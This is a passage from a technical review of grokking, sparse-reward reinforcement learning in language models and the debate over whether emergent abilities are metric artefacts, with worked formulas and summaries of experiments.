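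"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" tested its explanation by comparing networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, with networks that had learned the general algorithm. The memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, and the general ones didn't. The size of the weights needed also varied a lot between random seeds.

They then made two predictions about behaviour that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported:

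- **Ungrokking.** If a network that has learned the general algorithm continues training on a small enough subset of its data, it should go back to memorising. Varma and colleagues took networks with 100% test accuracy and did this with subsets of many sizes. Below a certain size, the final test accuracy dropped almost to zero. The size at which this happened was nearly the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts.
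- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with a late rise to only partial accuracy, such as 83%. Many others stayed at intermediate levels for a long time, some for millions of passes through the data.

Ungrokking is stronger evidence for the theory than semi-grokking. The theory predicted ungrokking in advance, and random drift among equally good solutions would not explain why networks consistently lose the general one. For semi-grokking, the theory also allowed for networks that end up with only one circuit.

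Like the crossovers in free energy, the critical dataset size determines which solution training favours but not how long training takes to reach it. Varma and colleagues don't explain why general circuits develop more slowly. Their theory also depends on weight decay, although some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits to some extent, but they don't test this.

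### Slow representations and late features

Other explanations focus on how the network represents its inputs internally. Ziming Liu and colleagues studied a simple addition task and argued that generalisation requires a structured representation, such as numbers placed in order along a line. As Varma and colleagues describe that work, the network generalises perfectly once it has enough data to determine the structure. On this view, grokking is slow because the representation forms slowly, and the structure should appear inside the network as test performance improves.

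Modular addition fits this account fairly well, since the network arranges its numbers on circles. But the account doesn't explain semi-grokking, as Varma and colleagues point out. It also doesn't explain why a network with a working general circuit would lose it when trained on less data, unless something favours memorising in that case.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, give a more specific reason for the delay. A network trains lazily if its weights move so little that its output is approximately a linear function of the changes:

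*f*(*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · (*w* − *w*₀),

where *w*₀ are the initial weights and ∇*f* is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The network then fits the data by combining the features it had at random initialisation. In rich training, the features themselves change. Grokking can occur if the initial features are good enough to fit the training data but not to generalise, and the network learns better ones later.

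Their main example is a two-layer network that learns the square of a *D*-dimensional input's component along one direction. A lazy network needs a number of examples proportional to *D*² to learn this function, while a network that learns features may need only about *D*. With 100 dimensions, this is roughly 10,000 examples compared with 100, ignoring constants. Grokking is possible between these two amounts. With too little data, the network never generalises, and with plenty, the training and test losses fall together.

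Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant, *α*. If *α* is 100, the weights need to move only a hundredth as far to change the output by a given amount, so the features stay almost fixed while the network fits the data. A large *α* lengthened the delay and a small one removed it. Changing *α* had the same effect in Nanda and colleagues' transformer and in a network that classified handwritten digits. It doesn't change the initial weights, so the delay must depend on more than the size of the weights.

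Later theory supports the two phases. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training that first moves quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one. The drift doesn't require a barrier or a random perturbation. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple linear models first, attributes grokking to poor initialisation, with weights that are too large relative to the target.

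Smaller initial weights shorten the delay before generalisation because the network has to learn features from the start, whereas the product models predict that they lengthen plateaus in the training loss. A network with very small initial weights can therefore have a long training-loss plateau without grokking, and one with large initial weights can grok without such a plateau.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the move from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed feature learning but not necessary. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the linear approximation broke down early, but the network still took a long time to generalise.

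### A first-order transition

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) explains grokking with statistical physics. It considers networks trained with added noise and weight decay until the distribution of their weights stops changing. The theory varies the number of examples, the strength of the noise and the width of the network, but doesn't include training time.

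In one of their two models, the network has to learn a target that depends on a single direction in the input. Rubin and colleagues track the overlap between each neuron's weights and that direction. At first, every neuron fluctuates around an overlap of zero. At a critical point, overlaps near 1 and −1 become equally favourable, and some neurons move there while others stay behind, like droplets forming in a vapour. With still more data, all the neurons have large overlaps. The critical point depends on

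*u* = *n*²*σ*ₐ² / (*σ*⁴*dN*),

where *n* is the number of examples, *σ*² the noise strength, *d* the input dimension, *N* the width and *σ*ₐ² the scale of the output weights. With the other quantities fixed, doubling the number of examples makes *u* four times as large, and doubling the width halves it.

The transition also gets sharper as *d* increases, so it is collective. The theory predicts that the neurons split into distinct groups at a particular amount of data, which researchers can check without looking at the test loss.

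The theory is less useful for explaining the delay. Rubin and colleagues simplify their equations by replacing sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs. They acknowledge that this removes the difference between training and test performance, although they find similar changes in features with finite datasets. Their result shows that the preferred features can change abruptly with the amount of data, but it doesn't explain why a network with a fixed dataset takes thousands of updates to generalise.

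In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022) solve two simple models in which grokking is a phase transition, and calculate the distribution of waiting times before generalisation. Their explanation depends on the learned rule being local, as in a cellular automaton, so it may not apply to tasks like modular addition.

These accounts differ mainly in what they say holds the network back:

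| Account | What delays generalisation | What it predicts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | The efficient circuit grows slowly | Too little data makes a network return to memorising | Networks can grok without weight decay |
| Slow representation learning | The structured representation forms slowly | Generalisation requires enough data to determine the structure | Semi-grokking |
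| Lazy to rich training | The network keeps its initial features at first | Scaling down the output removes the delay | One transformer stopped being lazy early and still grokked |
| First-order transition | The data don't yet favour the useful features | Neurons split into groups at a critical amount of data | The theory has no training time |

### A linear model that groks

The hardest case for all of these explanations is a model that has no circuits and learns no features. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) studies such a model, a linear "student" function that learns to imitate a linear "teacher" function from random inputs and error-free outputs.

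The difference between student and teacher has one component for each direction in the input. The training examples vary more along some directions than others, and *ν* measures how much. If all the components start out equally large, the losses after time *t* are

training loss = average of *ν*e^(−4*ηνt*), and test loss = average of e^(−4*ηνt*),

where *η* is the learning rate and the average is over all directions. Where *ν* is small, the error shrinks slowly and hardly affects the training loss, but it counts fully towards the test loss. Suppose there are 0.9 input dimensions for every training example. *ν* then ranges from about 0.0026 to 3.8, and late in training the test loss is roughly 380 times the training loss. Both fall smoothly from the first step, but the test loss takes much longer to get equally low.

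To turn this into a classification task, Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error, averaged over the outputs, is below a threshold *ε*. The loss falls in the same way wherever the threshold is, but the accuracy curve can look very different. For a learning rate of 0.01, their formulas give these times:

| | 1 output, *ε* = 0.001 | 50 outputs, *ε* = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
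| Training accuracy rises from 10% to 90% | steps 70 to 1,900 | steps 68,000 to 92,000 |
| Test accuracy rises from 10% to 90% | steps 770 to 20,500 | steps 850,000 to 1,000,000 |

With one output, the rise in test accuracy is delayed but not sudden, since it takes more than 20 times as long as the flat period before it. It would look sudden only on a logarithmic axis. With 50 outputs and a stricter threshold, the rise takes less than a fifth as long as the flat period, so it counts as sudden.

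Averaging over 50 outputs makes the rise sharper because the errors on different examples become more similar, so most of them cross the threshold at about the same time. Nothing unusual happens to the student when accuracy jumps, and the test loss has already fallen by more than 99.9% by step 850,000.

In this model, the delay comes from the data and the jump from the threshold. Each component of the error shrinks at its own constant percentage rate, unaffected by the others, so the weights move more and more slowly. The model therefore doesn't fit even the broad reading of valley-finding and amplification.

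The length of the delay depends mainly on *λ*, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. For *λ* below 1 and very strict thresholds, it is approximately

ln(1/(1 − √*λ*)) / (2*η*(1 − √*λ*)²).

With a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 700 steps for *λ* = 0.5 and 56,000 for *λ* = 0.9. If there are more dimensions than examples, some directions never appear in the training data, and without weight decay the student never learns them. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) found grokking in other simple models too, and found that adding irrelevant dimensions to the inputs lengthened the delay. Levi and colleagues' formula predicts the longer delay as long as examples still outnumber dimensions.

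The linear model is a good reason to distrust an accuracy curve, but it doesn't explain every case of grokking. Kumar and colleagues distinguish grokking in accuracy from grokking in loss, where the test loss stays level or rises while the training loss falls. The linear model groks only in accuracy. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the test loss stayed flat and then dropped, and they found the new algorithm in the network's weights. A threshold on the error can't produce that pattern in the test loss or a new algorithm in the weights.

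### Does the size of the weights matter?

Researchers have tested these explanations against one another mostly by measuring the weight norm, which is the overall size of a network's weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark proposed that networks generalise once the norm falls to a suitable value. If weight decay of strength *γ* shrinks the norm exponentially from *W*₀ to a critical value *W*_c, the wait is

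*t* = ln(*W*₀/*W*_c) / *γ*.

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay before generalisation. But Kumar and colleagues argue that weight decay also moves a network out of lazy training, at a rate proportional to the strength of the decay. This implies the same relation, so testing it would not distinguish the explanations.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) provides evidence that grokking happens when the norm reaches a critical value. In five networks of the same width, the average norm at the moment of grokking was 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. Changing the activation function altered how quickly the norm fell but not the value at which the network grokked. However, the norm fell rapidly towards a low plateau, and the networks grokked near that plateau, where the norm changes little. Networks that grokked at quite different times could therefore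 have similar norms even if the norm didn't cause grokking.

Experiments without weight decay count against a critical norm as a general explanation of grokking. Kumar and colleagues trained a small network to add modulo 23 using plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm was rising. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for modular addition and subtraction with Adam. Golechha also found grokking with rising norms on handwritten digits and film reviews, according to *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), which defends a causal role for the norm. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) concludes from such results that a falling norm is neither necessary for grokking nor a reliable sign of it.

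These results show that grokking does not require the weight norm to fall, though the norm may still affect the timing when weight decay is present. They are also a serious problem for the original circuit efficiency explanation, according to which the general solution should need smaller weights than the memorising one to reach the same loss. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the general solution had larger weights.

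A broader version of the theory might survive, in which the general solution only has to be simpler by whatever measure training favours. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) found grokking with penalties that favour weights that are mostly zero, or matrices of low rank, even without large initial weights. The broader version would cover more cases, but to test it, researchers would have to identify the measure before seeing which solution the network ends up with.

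### Looking for grokking in language models

Grokking is harder to define for language-model pretraining. Kumar and colleagues note that it can't occur with unlimited data, because the training loss then matches the test loss throughout. Many language models are trained on most of their text only once, so their loss on each new batch is close to a test loss. A gap between the two losses can still develop for text that appears many times.

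*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) proposes a way to monitor the change from memorisation to generalisation without a test set. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for delayed generalisation in grammar, using models trained only to predict the next token. It argues that earlier work tested models on other tasks after LoRA fine-tuning (extra training that adjusts a small number of added weights), so a late improvement might come from the fine-tuning rather than from pretraining.

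The same paper mentions an argument that language models learn to copy in a "grokking-like" way when induction heads form. By the definitions used here, that would be abrupt learning, not grokking, if the loss on the text the model is currently training on drops at the same time. Convincing evidence of grokking would need a skill that the model uses on both repeated and new text, with low loss on the repeated text long before performance on the new text improves. Both would have to be measured on the same checkpoints, without further training.

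### Where amplification fits

The narrow reading fits the growth of the general circuit better than it fits the final jump. In modular addition, the embedding, the middle of the network and the output layer must all use the same frequencies, so they probably strengthen one another's gradients, as in other cases where several components learn together.

Varma and colleagues build this into a toy model of their theory. The strength of each circuit is the product of two numbers. The general circuit develops slowly because its numbers start close to zero, near the saddle of the two-weight model. The researchers chose the product to control the speed of learning, so the model shows that amplification could cause the delay, but not that it does in a real network. The model didn't grok when they removed the difference in speed or made the general circuit less efficient.

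Kumar and colleagues' network has similar feedback. When a neuron responds to the square of its input, the gradient along the useful direction is proportional to how far the neuron already points that way, so its weights reinforce one another's growth. But lazy training starts with comparatively large weights, away from the saddle at zero, so this case fits the narrow reading only if we drop the saddle requirement.

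Some experiments that speed up grokking are consistent with this picture. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* cites work that shortens the delay by magnifying the slowly changing part of the gradient, which suggests that a weak, steady signal is present during the delay. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) cites a method that transfers embeddings from a weaker model. Supplying one part early should help if the parts amplify one another, but also if forming a good representation is the slowest step.

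Clamping could separate these possibilities, as it did for induction heads. Researchers could train the addition network with perfect embeddings from the start, with a perfect output layer, and with both, and measure the restricted loss each time. If the parts amplify one another, each should develop faster when the others are in place. Repeating the runs with different strengths of weight decay would show how much of the remaining delay is due to cleanup.

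## Reinforcement learning when rewards are rare

The networks in the previous sections learned from data that contained the right answers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For maths and programming problems, the reward is usually 1 if a program accepts the final answer and 0 if it doesn't. A model that always fails gets the same reward for everything it tries, so it has nothing to learn from and its success rate stays at zero.

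### One adjustable number

In the simplest case, a single weight *θ* (a logit) sets the probability of success:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)).

The expected reward is then *p*. Policy gradient, the standard family of methods, moves the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, so

d*θ*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*).

A small change in *θ* changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, which gives

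d*p*/d*t* = *p*²(1 − *p*)².

The time to go from *p*₀ to *p* is *F*(*p*) − *F*(*p*₀), where *F*(*p*) = 2 ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + 1/(1 − *p*) − 1/*p*. Starting from *p* = 0.001, the model takes about 1,013 units of time to reach 50%, but the rise from 10% to 90% takes only about 27, so the flat period is nearly 40 times as long as the rise.

Training on correct answers with cross-entropy would move *θ* at the speed 1 − *p* instead. Policy gradient has an extra factor of *p*, because the model has to produce a success before training can reinforce it. That factor makes a large difference to the wait:

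| Starting *p* | Time to 50%, policy gradient | Time to 50%, shown the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 10.2 |

While *p* is small, it grows at a rate of about *p*², the same law as for a small weight in the three-weight model, so 1/*p* falls by about 1 per unit of time. Halfway through the wait, the success rate has only doubled, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

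A model that is initially equally likely to pick any of 1,000 options, only one of which is correct, also has *p* = 0.001. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, gradient ascent on such choices stays stuck for a number of steps proportional to the number of options.

### Most groups contain no success

The derivation uses the exact gradient, but in practice the training program estimates it from a limited number of attempts. In GRPO, a common method for language models, the model attempts each question several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the question has no effect on the weights.

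With 16 attempts per question and *p* = 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups contain a success. At *p* = 0.01 the share is 15%, and at *p* = 0.1 it is 81%. The empty groups concentrate learning in a few updates, which makes progress depend more on chance. They don't slow learning on average, because the average gradient already includes them. If *p* is one in a million, a run of 1,000 steps with 768 attempts per step has a 46% chance of never producing a success. The usual version of GRPO also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. A lone success among 16 attempts then counts about four times as much, which shortens the wait but doesn't help a group with no success.

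Training can also make a rare success rarer. Each action's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is how much better it is than the current average (*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the general formula). A fairly good action that the model already takes often can therefore become more likely first, making a better one less likely. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the best action started at 5%, training was close to the optimum after 100 iterations. When it started at 1% and a worse one at 5%, training first moved towards a worse action and took more than 7,000 iterations to leave it.

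Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Their method gives more weight to actions that are both better than average and assigned low probability by the current model. For simple choice problems, they prove that an idealised version of the method makes the escape time depend only on the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. Much of the wait therefore comes from the learning rule, and a different rule can shorten it without making successes more common at the start.

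### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning can amplify a behaviour that the model already produces occasionally, or it can discover a new one through exploration. The boundary between the two depends on the number of attempts, because a language model gives every possible output some probability, however small. Researchers usually try to tell them apart with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

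*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

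Both changes can happen together if training concentrates on the problems the model already solves more often. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the original model almost always solves both problems, while the trained one solves only the first.

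Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the starting model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved from a set of school maths questions, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The starting model also gave high probability to solutions written by the trained model, although they tested this on only two problems. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model improved the score at every *k*.

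*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) tested 20 trained models whose starting models had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. It split each gain in single-attempt accuracy into three parts: finishing before the token limit more often, being right more often when finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. With tight limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. When the starting model already had room to finish, most of the gain came from being right more often.

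After subtracting problems that only the starting model solved, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. The starting model could probably have solved some of these problems with more than eight attempts. When Yang resampled or read 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5% were confirmed as newly solved. One of the physics sets included only problems that a related model could sometimes solve, which limited how many newly solved problems could appear, but a check on 671 unfiltered problems addressed this.

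*AuXSpec* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of 300 problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. However, the gap was still narrowing as the number of attempts increased, and a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Training made more problems solvable in practice, but the starting model may still have had some chance of solving them.

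The evidence suggests that, on standard maths and programming problems, reinforcement learning usually amplifies abilities the model already has. However, starting models often have some success on these problems already, which makes them a poor test of whether reinforcement learning can produce new abilities.

### Sudden success on tasks the base model failed

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built DELTA, a benchmark to test tasks that the model couldn't solve before reinforcement learning. In one family of puzzles, the model has to write a program, in an unfamiliar language, that accepts strings containing a given pattern of colours. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

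Training with a reward only for fully correct programs made no progress. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test cases each program passed. That reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, but the model still wrote almost no fully correct programs. When they continued training this model with the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%.

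Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but it is closer to abrupt learning because success on the training puzzles was also flat beforehand. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make common successes more common, but weaker evidence of discovery from rare rewards alone, because the partial credit supplied information that the all-or-nothing reward didn't. The original success rate also may not have been zero. Failing all 12,800 attempts is compatible with a rate of about 1 in 4,300, which would produce a success every five or six training steps.

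They describe the 450 flat steps as exploration, but slow growth in the success rate could look the same. In the one-weight model, going from 0.01% to 1% takes 99% of the time needed to go from 0.01% to 50%. Pooling the attempts from many neighbouring steps to estimate the success rate during the plateau could distinguish the two possibilities. If the success rate was growing as in the one-weight model, 1/*p* should have fallen linearly.

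Saving successful attempts and reusing them when the same puzzle came up again made the jump happen earlier, as did showing the model which test cases it had failed. Training on related puzzles first also helped, but only if they required a similar kind of pattern matching. Puzzles of similar difficulty about binary numbers didn't help. On a harder family of puzzles, the rate of full success stayed at zero even with partial credit.

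*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that training should deliberately reward new and diverse behaviour. This addresses the bottleneck more directly than sampling more of the model's usual answers. However, in a small experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, Yang tried five ways of supplying the physical setup of problems that the model almost never solved, and found no clear benefit on new problems beyond ordinary reinforcement learning.

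### Easier problems as stepping stones

A model can also reach a hard problem through easier ones. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, studied a simplified transformer that already knows how to carry out each step of a calculation but must learn which step comes next. For a problem with *L* steps, the gradient is approximately proportional to

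Δ^*L*(1 − Δ),

where Δ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct next result to an unrelated one. If Δ is 0.5, this is about 0.016 for 5 steps and 0.00000000000001 for 45. Suppose that training on short problems raises Δ to 0.95 for both lengths. The value for 45 steps is then 0.005, large enough to learn from. The model has made hidden progress on the long problems without solving any of them.

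Huang and colleagues prove that if only the final answer earns a reward, the initial gradient is exponentially small beyond a certain length. Supervised training on the intermediate steps avoids this problem. They also prove that training on a mixture of lengths works well when the gaps between them are small, because each length becomes learnable while the one before it still provides a useful gradient. With large gaps, the model nearly masters one length, then plateaus for a long time before it suddenly learns the next.

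They tested this on multiplication. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on three- or four-digit numbers passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps, but one trained only on five-digit numbers stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. When the training data mixed several lengths with small gaps between them, models learned the lengths in order. With large gaps, accuracy on the next length had a long plateau, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero. The experiments support the prediction of plateaus better than the prediction that every plateau eventually ends in a jump.

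### How many successes a run needs

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a useful action has to succeed before a model adopts it in training. The models played a text game in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works. If it fails repeatedly, the player should switch to another tool. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games, so they could control how often the switch appeared in training before reinforcement learning began.

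When the switch was rare, most runs learned it for all nine tool rules or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. None of 90 runs learned it when it had appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the original games. Training even reduced the small probability that the models had given the switch by a quarter to a half, because the familiar tool kept earning rewards.

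A run's chance of learning the switch depended on the expected number of groups containing a successful switch, which the researchers calculated from the base model before training. The chance was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80. The number of attempts mattered less: with the same 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256, because a second success in the same group adds little.

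With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the supposedly undiscoverable switch. This supports treating discovery as a matter of degree, since an action that is out of reach with one training budget may be learnable with a larger one. The researchers fitted the odds to their own 400 runs, and changing the learning rate, optimiser or model size moved the threshold, so 35 is not a general constant. The split between runs also doesn't show how suddenly each successful run improved.

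### The "aha moment"

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning produces a new ability concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek trained this model directly from the DeepSeek-V3 base model, rewarding correct answers and the right format. During training, the model's answers became longer and more accurate, and it began to reconsider earlier steps, often with phrases like "wait". DeepSeek called this an "aha moment".

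*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested R1-Zero's base model on 500 maths questions and found that it already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero did so more often, but answers with more self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a replication in which self-reflection was present before reinforcement learning began. By contrast, *SRPO* (2025) reports that its model rarely checked its work or backtracked early in training, then gradually did so more often.

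In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. Across 18 reinforcement learning runs from base models that hardly used the word, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. In the OLMo-3 model family, the word became common during an earlier stage of training that included examples of reasoning, and reinforcement learning then increased its frequency from about 5 to 13 per thousand tokens.

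A word count can miss reflection expressed in other ways, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning never teaches a model to check its work. Kou and colleagues also inserted arithmetic errors into partial solutions and found that reinforcement learning had made OLMo-3's inherited habit of writing "wait" more sensitive to mistakes. After training, the model wrote "wait" after 74% of the errors, up from 47%, while its rate after correct steps rose only from 20% to 25%.

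*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models rarely change their approach in the middle of an answer, and that accuracy is usually lower when they do. A model may change its approach because it is already going wrong, so this association doesn't show that the change lowers accuracy. But the paper also found almost no changes that improved performance. Overall, the "aha moment" looks more like an existing habit being amplified than a sudden new ability.

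### How far the account carries over

Learning from rare rewards fits the broad reading of valley-finding and amplification, because each success makes later successes more likely. This leads to two testable predictions. Raising the initial success rate should shorten the wait before performance improves by a predictable amount, and showing the model correct answers should remove most of that wait.

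Learning from rare rewards can be slow even without a saddle or a second parameter that strengthens the first. The one-weight model has only one parameter, and it has no saddle because its gradient reaches zero only as *θ* goes to plus or minus infinity. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) describes learning from sparse rewards as a climb on a surface made of quadratic penalties and a bell-shaped reward term. Far from the centre of the bell, the reward term is almost flat, so it contributes little to the gradient.

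Parameters strengthen one another when success requires several correct decisions. If two independent decisions are right with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, the gradient of the success probability with respect to the first decision's logit is *q*₁*q*₂(1 − *q*₁). This gradient is proportional to *q*₂, so improving the second decision speeds up learning of the first. Multi-step problems therefore have the feedback that the narrow reading describes, though they don't require a saddle.

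Finding the valley can depend more on chance than it did in sparse parity, where the gradient favoured the correct bits from the start. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model trained on a single type of problem gets no such guidance until its first success, so it has to find that success by chance. The share of the plateau spent on this search depends on the success rate and the number of attempts. With 768 attempts per step, a model with a 0.1% success rate should succeed within the first few steps, and almost all of its plateau is slow growth. At a success rate of one in a million, the search alone takes about 1,300 steps on average.

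## Jumps produced by composite tasks and by the choice of metric

An all-or-nothing test can make steady progress look sudden. It has no effect on training, unlike an all-or-nothing reward, which prevents a model from learning from partly right answers. Suppose each problem takes ten steps, one error spoils the answer, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of the problems (0.8^10). At 95% per step it solves 60%, and at 99% it solves 90%.

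Whether this counts as a sudden gain depends on how step accuracy improves during training. The table compares two cases. In the first, step accuracy rises linearly from 0 to 100% over 100,000 updates. In the second, the error rate per step starts at 100% and halves every 10,000 updates. The "wait" is the time until the model solves 10% of the problems, and the "rise" is the additional time it takes to reach 90%.

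| Steps per problem | Straight line: wait, then rise | Halving errors: wait, then rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000, then 80,000 | 1,500, then 32,000 |
| 10 | 79,000, then 20,000 | 23,000, then 43,000 |
| 100 | 98,000, then 2,200 | 55,000, then 44,000 |

In the straight-line case, longer problems make the gain very sudden. In the other case, they delay the gain, but the rise takes about as long for 100 steps as for 10. A sudden gain therefore requires both many steps and a step accuracy that keeps rising quickly when it is already high, which is where many learning curves flatten out.

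### The "mirage" argument

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that scoring rules explain many of the jumps reported across model sizes. For illustration, they assume that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters *N*:

loss = (*N*/*c*)^*α*,

where *c* and *α* are constants and *α* is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then e^(−loss). If errors are independent, the probability of getting all *L* tokens of an answer right is e^(−*L* × loss), while the expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − e^(−loss)).

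Suppose an answer has five digits, each a separate token. A model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2 per digit, and every tenfold increase in size divides the loss by √10:

| Parameters | Each digit right | All five right | Wrong digits on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 14% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 10 billion | 53% | 4% | 2.3 |
| 100 billion | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 94% | 73% | 0.3 |

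The number of wrong digits falls from the start, but the share of fully correct answers stays close to zero at first. On a test with 1,000 problems, the smallest model would almost certainly score exactly zero, which makes the later rise look even more like a new ability. Testing too few large models can also hide how gradual the rise is.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric can produce a jump, using four models from the GPT-3 family with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped with model size. When the researchers instead counted the tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved gradually with size. Using more test problems, they also found that even the smallest model gave exact answers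 more often than chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Over 92% of the jumps in a hand-made list appeared under two of BIG-Bench's 39 main scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives full credit if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. The multiple-choice score can create a jump even when a task doesn't require a sequence of steps, because on a question with two options, raising the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1. For the LaMDA family of language models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities.

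Finally, they created jumps in image models, where they knew of no previously reported jumps. Networks that classified handwritten digits improved smoothly with size when each image counted separately, but showed a jump when they got credit only for classifying a whole group of digits correctly. Networks that compressed and reconstructed photographs also showed a jump when the score counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff, although their average error fell smoothly.

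The image experiments show that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model. The arithmetic experiment is better evidence that a metric caused a jump in a language model, because it scored the same outputs in two ways. The paper says that language models may still have real emergent abilities. Its comparisons are between models of different sizes, so they don't show what happens within a single training run.

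### Does a better metric always remove the jump?

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes the score that the BIG-Bench analysis used to identify jumps. The score divides the gap between the best and worst results by the median change between neighbouring models. If four models of increasing size get 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the changes are 5, 10 and 70 points, with a median of 10, so the score is 85/10, or 8.5. This is below the threshold for a jump, even though the last model does far better than the one before it. The survey adds that changing the metric doesn't make performance predictable on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation.

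Partial credit can also be misleading. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, give the example of a sum whose answer is 21. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit and get the same credit, although 22 is much closer. A score that ignores the structure of a task may therefore be a poor measure of progress on it, but this doesn't refute the finding that the GPT-3 models' outputs improved gradually.

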